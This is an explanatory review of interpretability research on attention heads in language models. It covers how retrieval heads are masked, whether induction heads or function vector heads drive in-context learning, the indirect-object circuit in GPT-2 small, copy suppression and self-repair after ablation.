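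They also masked heads in Mistral 7B on other tasks. In question answering about recent news articles, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell to 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads masked and to 32.3 with 100. It stayed above 55 when random heads were masked instead.

The results on reasoning are less clear-cut. When the model wrote out its steps, masking 50 retrieval heads lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 45.1% to 22.1%, and masking 100 lowered it to 2.0%. But masking 100 random heads also lowered it, to 21.3%. Wu and colleagues add that masking hardly matters when the model answers directly from what it learned in training. Their general-knowledge results support this, with accuracy between 54% and 57% whichever heads they masked. The mathematics results can't support it, because the intact model solved only 2.5% of the problems without written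 steps.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a score that counts only exact copies may miss heads that retrieve a passage by its meaning. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) looked for one type of head that such a score may miss. They hid an English needle and asked for the answer in another language. A head scored a hit if it attended to the English counterpart of the word the model was generating. They call heads of this type retrieval-transition heads.

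The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems, averaged over English, Chinese, German and Swahili. The intact model scored 60.7%.

| Heads masked | Random | Retrieval | Retrieval-transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 54.2% | 58.7% | 22.8% |
| 25 | 52.0% | 38.9% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 42.0% | 13.1% | 2.5% |

The transition heads clearly matter for this task. Whether masking retrieval heads lowers accuracy more than masking random heads depends on how many are masked. With 15 masked, accuracy fell more for random heads. Most of the difference came from Swahili, where accuracy fell from 48.0% to 28.4% with random heads masked and stayed at 48.0% with retrieval heads masked.

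### What masking the scores does to a head

Patel and colleagues describe their mask exactly. For each chosen head, they set the whole matrix of match scores to −10⁹ before the softmax, and they write that the attention probabilities then approach zero. The mathematics doesn't support this. If all n scores in a row have the same value c, then each position gets the weight

e^c / (n · e^c) = 1/n

whatever c is. A score of −10⁹ removes a position only if other positions in the row keep ordinary scores. This is how transformers normally hide later tokens from earlier ones, which may be where the idea came from. When every score is −10⁹, the weights still sum to 1, and the head attends equally to everything it can see. Its output is

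( (1/n) Σ_j v_j ) W_O

which is the plain average of the values in the current text, and in general not zero.

Suppose head A of the toy model can attend to four positions on the first prompt. It puts all its weight on one, which contributes (2, 1), and the other three would contribute nothing even if the head attended to them. With uniform attention, the head's output is (0.5, 0.25), and the score falls from 3 to 1.5. Under zero ablation, the score falls to 1.

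Setting the attention weights to 0 gives zero output only if it is done after the softmax. Every term of the weighted sum is then 0, as in ordinary zero ablation. The instructions for Wu and colleagues' code, copied in ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024), describe two versions, "masking the given head in the attention matrix or masking the query". The code needs a separate version for FlashAttention, a fast implementation that doesn't return the attention matrix. If masking the query means setting it to zero, every dot product with a key is 0 and attention is again uniform. Masking in the attention matrix gives zero output if it sets the weights to 0 after the softmax, and uniform attention if it overwrites the scores with a constant before the softmax.

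| What the researcher changes | What the head then writes |
|---|---|
| Attention weights set to 0 after the softmax | Zero |
| All scores set to one constant before the softmax | Plain average of the values in the text |
| Query set to zero | Plain average of the values in the text |
| Query set to its average over other texts | Average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches a fixed query |

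The difference between zero and uniform attention may not matter much for the needle test. Under uniform attention, a 10-token needle in a 50,000-token text gets 0.02% of the weight, so hardly any of it reaches the output. Uniform attention also prevents the head from selecting a passage, which is the ability the retrieval experiments test.

The choice of replacement matters more for the comparison with random heads. As the first section described, some heads write almost nothing when no token matches their query. Zeroing such a head while it is idle would do little, but uniform attention makes it write an average of the whole text into the residual stream. This creates a clear opportunity for spoofing, and may be part of why random masking reduced the accuracy of Patel's Llama model so much.

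Spoofing may also have inflated the effect of the transition heads. Patel and colleagues took the questions from a German general-knowledge exam that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong both with transition heads masked and with retrieval heads masked, and used another language model to classify the errors. Incoherent text, such as endless repetition, made up 64% of the errors with transition heads masked, compared with 13% with retrieval heads masked. This may be because transition heads are needed to turn ideas into German, as Patel and colleagues believe. But a strange average from 25 heads, most of them in the middle layers, could also make the text incoherent. Repeating the experiment with mean or resample ablation would help separate the two explanations.

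*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses the replacement in the last row of the table. The paper calls it mean ablation, but it averages the head's query rather than its output. While the model generates its answer, each chosen head receives the same average query at every step. The keys still come from the current text, so the head still attends more to some positions than to others, but its query no longer depends on the question.

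They chose the heads based on what each head outputs. For each position j, their score measures how much the part of the head's output that comes from j raises the logit of the correct answer token. It then subtracts the contribution of the rest of the text, scaled to the needle's length, from the needle's contribution. This picks out a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and raises the logit of "Yuki", the name of the person in the needle. Wu and colleagues' score would miss that head because the text it attends to doesn't match the answer.

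On questions that can't be answered by copying, Qwen3 8B scored 0.401 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with the correct answer. Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered the score to 0.000. Ablating 50 heads ranked by Wu and colleagues' method lowered it to 0.292, and ablating random heads never lowered it below 0.358.

Gema and colleagues tested whether the fixed query had broken the model altogether, which could also explain a collapse to zero. They gave the ablated model simple sums and questions about well-known facts, and it was as accurate as the intact model. They also ablated heads that push strongly towards the correct answer but draw mainly on text outside the needle. Retrieval barely changed, so removing any 50 heads that push towards the answer isn't enough to cause the collapse.

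## Do induction heads produce in-context learning?

The heads that retrieve a needle from a long text resemble induction heads, which researchers had described earlier. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that these heads produce most in-context learning, in which a model uses material in the prompt to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. Their best evidence came from removing heads. The best evidence against the proposal, three years later, also came from removing heads, but the two experiments measured different things and called both "in-context learning".

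### Two heads working in sequence

Suppose a model's input is "red fox saw red". If the earlier pattern continues, the next token is "fox". To predict it, a head at the second "red" would have to attend to the token that followed the first "red". A single head can't do this from the tokens alone, because the key at "fox" depends only on the residual stream at that position, which at first contains no information about the preceding token. An induction head therefore relies on a head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, which copies information about each token to the position after it.

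| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | Nothing useful |
| 2 | fox | "The token before this was *red*" |
| 3 | saw | "The token before this was *fox*" |
| 4 | red | "The token before this was *saw*" |

At position 4, the induction head computes its query from the current token, "red". The query matches the key at position 2, where the previous-token head has written "red". The induction head attends to that position and copies "fox" from it, raising its logit. The two heads compare tokens instead of using a stored list of pairs, so they can also complete pairs that never occurred in training.

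Nobody can yet read this mechanism off the weights of a large model with feed-forward layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens, where a head can't score well just by attending to words that plausibly come next. There are two tests:

- Prefix matching: when a random sequence repeats, the head attends to the token that followed the current token last time.
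- Copying: the head's direct contribution to the output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a formula for prefix matching. For a sequence of N random tokens shown twice, the score is

I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ a_{i, i−N+1}, summed from i = N + 1 to 2N − 1

Position i holds the same token as position i − N, so i − N + 1 is the position just after the first occurrence. A head that puts all its attention there scores 1.

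To measure copying, Olsson and colleagues compute the share of a head's total logit increase that goes to the token it attends to. Later studies often skip this test and use the attention score alone. This is somewhat risky because, in models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that score well on prefix matching but mostly raise the logits of other tokens.

### Two measures under one name

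In-context learning often means few-shot learning. The prompt contains several solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one, such as "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", and the researcher measures how often the model answers the unsolved one correctly.

Olsson and colleagues measured something broader. On ordinary text, a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more context to draw on. Their score compares the average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens:

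score = L(50) − L(500)

They chose these two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but other choices gave similar results. In nearly all their trained models with more than one layer, the score was about 0.4 nats. This means the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5.

The score is about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, its loss falls by roughly the same amount as the small model's. The score therefore misses most of a large model's advantage on short prompts. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, recommend calling the score the token-loss difference, to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy.

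### The case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, ranging from one-layer models without feed-forward layers to 40-layer models with 13 billion parameters, and carried out more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. They made six arguments:

1. Induction heads appear in the same short window of training in which the token-loss difference jumps from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. One-layer models never form induction heads, and their token-loss difference stays small.
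2. Changing the architecture shifts both events together. When the researchers let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, a model no longer needed a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then made the same jump, and two-layer models made it earlier.
3. Removing induction heads from small trained models greatly reduces the token-loss difference.
4. Some heads that pass both tests also match patterns less literally. One head in the 40-layer model attends to the corresponding word when a text repeats a sentence in another language.
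5. In small attention-only models, the weights show how induction heads work, and copying what came next last time ought to help with later tokens.
6. Large models go through the same changes in training as small ones, so they probably use the same mechanism.

The first argument shows only a correlation. Induction requires combining heads from different layers, and a model that learns to do this may gain other abilities at the same time. But some signs point more specifically to induction. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became worse during this window at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The second argument shows that a one-layer model needs little more than induction to make the jump, but a larger model might also use other mechanisms. Only the ablations test what a trained model depends on.

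### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

Olsson's group describes two ways of zeroing a head. One, full ablation, is ordinary zero ablation, in which every later layer is recomputed with the head's output set to zero. This changes the queries, keys and values of later heads, so those heads may attend to different positions.

Pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs:

1. Run the intact model, save the attention pattern of every head, and discard the output.
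2. Run the model again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and make every head use its saved pattern.

Under pattern-preserving ablation, later heads receive different values but attend to the same positions as before. In "red fox saw red", fully ablating the previous-token head stops the induction head from finding "fox". With pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head still attends to "fox", because its saved pattern comes from the intact run. The previous-token head then looks almost useless, although the mechanism can't work without it. Olsson's main results use pattern-preserving ablation, so an effect that depends on both types of head appears to come from the induction heads.

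Its advantage is that it makes a model without feed-forward layers almost linear. With the attention weights fixed, a head's output is just a weighted sum of what it reads, multiplied by constant matrices. Take a model with head A in its first layer and head B in its second, and write Ax for what A adds when the stream is x. The stream starts as x_0 and becomes x_0 + Ax_0 after the first layer. B reads this sum, so the final stream is

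x_0 + Ax_0 + Bx_0 + BAx_0

The logits are the same sum multiplied by a matrix, apart from the rescaling in the final normalisation. The term x_0 depends only on the current token, so it can't contribute to in-context learning. Removing a head deletes exactly the terms that contain it.

The effects of removing different heads are nearly additive. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1, head A adds half of what it reads, and then head B adds twice what it reads. The four terms x_0, Ax_0, Bx_0 and BAx_0 are 1, 0.5, 2 and 1, which sum to 4.5. Removing A lowers the sum by 1.5 and removing B lowers it by 3, but removing both lowers it by only 3.5, because each single removal also deletes the shared term BAx_0. Heads in the same layer have no shared terms. The induction heads in Olsson's attention-only models are in the last layer, so their effects on the logits add up exactly, apart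 from the normalisation. Their effects on the loss may still not add up, because the loss isn't linear in the logits.

Feed-forward layers break this additivity because they aren't linear. Removing a head might push a neuron's input out of its working range even if the head had no real role in the task. A feed-forward layer might also normally use the outputs of two heads but work with either one alone.

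Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) report in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* that full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results in their small models. However, they measured how well a model's predictions match human reading times, so their result may not carry over to in-context learning.

### What the ablations found

In small attention-only models, induction heads seem to account for almost all of the token-loss difference from the time they form until the end of training. In small models with feed-forward layers, removing induction heads also reduces the difference, but Olsson and colleagues consider this only suggestive evidence that the heads are its main source.

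"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations on its full-scale models, because a bigger model has more heads to test and each test takes longer. By its estimate, the computation needed grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model with 1,000 times as many parameters would need about 10,000 times as much. For large models, the evidence for its claim is therefore limited to correlations, a few examples and extrapolation.

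Removing most of the other heads *raised* the token-loss difference, but this doesn't show that those heads were impeding in-context learning. A model can often predict a token either from general knowledge of the language or from something earlier in the text. Removing a head that supplies general knowledge can therefore do less harm later in the text, where there is more context to make up for the loss. Suppose removing such a head raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5 nats at token 50 and from 2.6 to 2.8 at token 500. The token-loss difference rises from 0.4 to 0.7, even though the model has become worse at both positions.

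### From token loss to few-shot tasks

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) extended the claim to few-shot learning in much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing a small share of the induction heads lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to near chance. After this removal, the models did little better on language tasks with examples in the prompt than without them.

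*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, which follows their method, describes zero ablation as setting a head's attention scores to −∞. This would leave the softmax undefined, because every exponential would be zero and the softmax divides by their sum. The code must handle this case separately, so we can't tell from the description what the ablated heads output.

Crosbie and Shutova also blocked particular induction connections without removing the whole head. This tests induction more specifically, because a head may do other things too.

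### Function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with a second type, the function vector head, whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Eric Todd and colleagues had shown in 2024 that adding such outputs to a model can make it perform the task without examples. Yin and Steinhardt used their method to score every head:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms, and average the head's output. Call this average ā.
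2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "short". The prompt no longer shows the task clearly.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt twice, once as it is and once with ā in place of the head's output.

The score is the increase in the probability p of the correct answer y:

S = p(y | shuffled prompt, head output = ā) − p(y | shuffled prompt)

They averaged this score over tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. If replacing one head's output raised the probability of the right antonym from 5% to 20%, that head would score 0.15 on that prompt. The score shows whether the head's output can restore information about the task, but not whether the intact model depends on that head.

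They scored the heads of 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Then they removed 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its mean, starting with the highest-scoring heads of each type. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used for scoring.

Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the gap was larger in larger models. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, which at first seems to support Crosbie and Shutova.

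But induction heads and function vector heads overlap. In each of 12 models, Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector score. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the others only 5% to 15% of the top induction heads were also top function vector heads. Most function vector heads nevertheless had high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile, so removing the top 10% of heads by induction score also removes many function vector heads.

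They therefore repeated the experiment with a control they call exclusion. When removing induction heads, they spared any that were also in the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it considerably. Zero ablation, and replacing a head's output with that of another random head, gave similar results.

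This is strong evidence that larger models can do these tasks without most of their induction heads, but the control doesn't separate the two mechanisms as well. A head in both top groups is never removed, so the experiment can't show which of its two functions matters. And because the control spares only the top 2% of induction heads, many of the function vector heads it removes may still rank in the top 10% for induction.

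### Why the two studies disagree

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the token-loss difference and found the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. They think the choice of measure is the main reason for the disagreement.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the exclusion experiment and shows how this can happen. It tests a standard model, a model that gained layers during training and a model that runs some of its layers repeatedly. In all three, few-shot accuracy again depended more on function vector heads. The paper also measures how much removing 9% of the heads increases the loss at each position in a 4,096-token text. Removing function vector heads raised the loss early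 in the text, and the increase then mostly levelled off. The increase from removing induction heads kept growing with position, and in the two non-standard models it eventually exceeded the increase from removing function vector heads.

The token-loss difference subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so an equal increase at both cancels out. If removing function vector heads adds 0.3 nats at both token 50 and token 500, the difference doesn't change, although the model predicts worse at both positions. If removing induction heads adds 0.05 nats at token 50 and 0.25 at token 500, the difference falls by 0.2. By this measure only the induction heads matter, even though removing them raises the loss less at both positions.

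The overlap explains some of the earlier few-shot results, since Crosbie and Shutova didn't control for function vector heads. But their abstract pattern tasks may still depend on induction, because those tasks are closer to literal repetition than most of Yin and Steinhardt's.

Model size also matters. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, removing induction heads had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy to removing function vector heads, but this is hard to interpret because no head in that model had a high function vector score. Olsson's group could also run ablations only in small models, so it was risky to assume that large models rely on the same heads.

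Model size can't fully explain the disagreement, because the results also differ for small models. In Yin and Steinhardt's models below 160 million parameters, removing either type of head did not affect the token-loss difference significantly more than removing random heads, whereas Olsson's group found large effects in small models. The clearest results from Olsson's group came from models without feed-forward layers, with head outputs set to zero and attention patterns frozen. Yin and Steinhardt used ordinary transformers and replaced each head's output with its mean. Running both kinds of ablation on the same small models would show which difference matters.

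### Induction during training

Induction heads may help a model learn to use examples even if the finished model hardly needs these heads. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of these had earlier scored highly on induction, and their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function vector head into an induction head.

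They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so this can't be the only way such heads form. They also consider that function vector heads might combine induction with something else, but then removing the ones with low induction scores shouldn't have hurt accuracy so much. Removing heads from a trained model can't show whether the model needed induction during training to learn the function vector mechanism.

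In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to encourage induction by inserting short sequences of random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Other versions used reversed copies or a mixture of both. They trained all models of the same size with the same amount of computation.

At the two smaller sizes, induction heads formed in earlier layers than in models trained only on natural text. But scores on standard few-shot benchmarks hardly changed, and at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks like those in Yin and Steinhardt's study. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on those simple tasks after removing either the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer or the same number of random heads.

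| Model | Natural text: induction | Natural text: random | With exact copies: induction | With exact copies: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that stronger induction scores don't mean a model depends more on induction. The benchmark results support this conclusion, but the ablations are weaker evidence. They selected the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one. The smallest model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so this rule selects one head per layer. Only three of those 12 heads had positive induction scores in the natural-text version. If they used the same minimum for the ablations, most of the "induction heads" they removed from that model weren't induction heads. An accuracy gain of 17% from removing random heads also suggests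 a lot of noise. Because they didn't exclude function vector heads from the ablations, their results don't contradict Yin and Steinhardt's.

Aoyama and Wilcox trained two-layer models with a penalty on the attention pattern that defines induction. Prefix-matching scores stayed close to zero, and the token-loss difference was lower than in normal models. This supports Olsson's claim about small models with evidence that doesn't depend on removing heads from a trained model.

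However, preventing the attention pattern doesn't always prevent copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that models trained with a similar penalty still learned to repeat random sequences, by reading the information from a neighbouring position. Resetting the weights of induction heads during training also failed, because the models formed more induction heads than they would have otherwise.

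### What counts as an induction head

Even on repeated random text, the task that defines induction heads, a few top-scoring heads don't account for all of a model's improvement. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), replacing the five highest-scoring heads with their mean outputs removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this improvement, depending on the model.

Function vector heads may not all be of one type either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) tests candidate heads in three Pythia models and divides them into "writers" and "cancellers". If some of these heads counteract others, removing a mixed group would understate the writers' contribution.

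The definition of induction heads may also be too narrow. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words by meaning, which it calls concept-level induction heads. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. The concept-level heads handled tasks such as translating single words, and Feucht and colleagues argue that these heads may matter more for in-context learning in general.

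A test on random tokens would probably miss concept-level induction heads, because random tokens don't form meaningful words. Yin and Steinhardt used such a test, so their results are evidence against token-level induction heads as the main source of few-shot accuracy in larger models, but not necessarily against concept-level ones.

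## Why does a model often keep working after an important head is removed?

The experiments on induction heads assumed that if a model needs a head, removing that head makes the model worse. This assumption failed in GPT-2 small for the three heads that do most to name the right person in a certain kind of sentence. Without them, the model preferred the right name almost as strongly as before, because other heads changed their output. Some heads contributed much more once the usual ones were gone, unlike in the redundancy that pruning reveals, where several heads do the same work all along.

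### The circuit for indirect object identification

The task is the one Li and Janson used to compare replacement values. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does this. They measured the model's performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences with varying names, places and objects, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

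A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal where it was |
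| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the position after the first and give the same signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end, pass this signal on, so that name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the end, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At the end, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over from the name movers after their removal |

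They removed a head by mean ablation, replacing its output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in these sentences, so no answer is right. An average over ordinary task sentences would still have carried the information that one of the names was repeated.

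To find out which heads affect which, they introduced path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's influence along one route only. To test whether a head affects the logits directly, they took three steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a three-name version, and save every head's output both times.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the chosen head its output from the three-name version and holding every other head at its output from the original.
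3. Compare the logit difference with the intact model's.

The other heads' outputs can't change, so any effect on the logits must bypass those heads. Feed-forward layers still recompute, so "direct" here includes routes through those layers. Pattern-preserving ablation, described in the previous section, is less strict because it fixes where later heads attend but lets the information they read there change.

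Path patching can also end at another head. To test whether a head affects a name mover's query, Wang and colleagues saved the query that step 2 would produce, then ran the original sentence again with only that query changed. They worked backwards from the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most, which identified them as the name movers. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.) They then patched the paths into the name movers' queries, which led them to the S-inhibition heads, and continued in the same way back to the early layers.

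### What happened when the name movers were gone

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once to look for any copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the model without these heads, heads that previously added little to the logit difference had become the main contributors.

They kept eight of these as backup name movers, using a cutoff they call arbitrary. Of the eight, four behave much like name movers even in the intact model, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John". The negative name movers also changed, pushing less against "Mary", and head 10.7 even began to favour it slightly.

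A circuit can do a task alone and still be an incomplete account of how the model does it. With everything outside the 26 heads mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the two scores. The scores stayed close when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes. But when the researchers searched for the sets that would make the scores differ most, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score. Even with the backup heads included, the circuit leaves out something that matters when some of its heads are removed.

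### Heads that lower the right answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 work against the correct name, which is odd, since training rewards correct predictions. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge, because a confident wrong answer is costly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it mostly does one thing, in three steps:

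1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

The same steps lower the model's score for "Mary" in the task sentence, even though copying gives the right answer there. On ordinary text, suppressing copies improves the model's predictions on balance.

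 McDougall and colleagues also found that head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads make it more so. This fits the guess about hedging, but they leave open why such heads form. (They also write that removing the head's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident, which contradicts this finding and may be a slip.)

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything else it does. At each position, they kept only what the head takes from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly there, and of that only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They then compared the damage with that of mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect, using KL divergence averaged over many texts:

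share explained = 1 − (KL with only copy suppression kept) / (KL with the head mean-ablated)

The result was 76.9%. This account of a head is unusually complete, but it doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act.

Copy suppression makes removing a name mover look less harmful. When nothing promotes "Mary", there is less to suppress, so the negative heads subtract less. McDougall and colleagues measured this by comparing each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after they removed the name movers. Suppose the negative heads go from −1.5 to −0.5 and the backup heads from 0.5 to 2. The negative heads then supply 1 of the total gain of 2.5, or 40%. In GPT-2 small, the negative heads supplied 39% of the gain.

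Unlike negative heads, backup heads raise the logit of a name they attend to, and they attend to it less when the name movers have already promoted it. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and the negative heads attend less to it, and both changes raise the score. McDougall and colleagues couldn't fully identify what the backup heads respond to. The part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary" had little effect on most of them.

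### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, so a model might learn to work with parts missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. So dropout isn't necessary for compensation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

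They used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model completes with "baseball". They removed whole attention layers, not single heads, by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the drop in that logit after the layer was removed. In most layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because removal might also disrupt later layers.

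Two changes partly compensated for the removal. In some examples, a later attention layer contributed more, as layer 20 did when they removed layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after the removal. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. The balance between them shifted with depth. At layer 23 of 32, almost the whole response came from the feed-forward layers, and the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of its variance.

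McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why we need to separate these two responses. One component writes x, which normally equals the input u. A later component writes f, and the output is y = x + f.

| | f | Intact output, u = 3 | Output with x set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −x | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 if x = u, otherwise u | 3 | 3 |

Removing component x leaves the output unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. With erasure, x never affected the output, whereas with self-repair, x supplied the whole output until it was removed and something else replaced it. So if removing a component has no effect, the component could have been either useless or vital.

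### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from single tasks to ordinary text and from layers to single heads. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Resample ablation usually brings that contribution close to zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it falls by 0.8, the formula gives −0.3, which means later components relied on the head and now contribute less to the correct logit. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and set it aside.

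The formula measures only a head's direct effect on the output. An S-inhibition head affects the output mostly through other heads, so the formula is little help in judging whether the model can replace it.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" removed heads one at a time in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of its training data, and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model made up for part of the loss on average, an effect called self-repair. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, even for a single head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. Some heads with substantial direct effects showed no clear relation between that effect and the result of removing them. It would therefore be misleading to give one percentage of repair for all heads,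 or even for one head on all tokens.

### The part played by normalisation

Some self-repair needs no later head or neuron at all, because removing a head also changes S, the divisor in the final normalisation, which grows with the vector's length. A head that helps to predict a token usually writes in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector. The new divisor S′ is smaller, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no later components to disturb, Rushing and Nanda derive

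Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the correct logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the divisor offsets almost two fifths of the head's direct effect.

The Pythia models compute each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the heads of the last layer, and any repair of those heads must come from it. Rushing and Nanda found such repair. They also measured the ratio for one head, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

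Across models, they estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is strongest. The figure is rough because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, to keep a few extreme values from dominating the average. Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For the head with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, normalisation would restore 0.15 on the first reading and 0.09 on the second.

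### A few neurons, and a possible reason

Rushing and Nanda also examined the late feed-forward layers that McGrath's group had studied, and they describe an effect they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

On any given token, a handful of neurons did much of the compensating. The last feed-forward layer tested in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on more than 40% of the tokens, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. These neurons differed between texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most active compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons made small changes that largely cancelled out, so the few strong neurons are only part of the mechanism.

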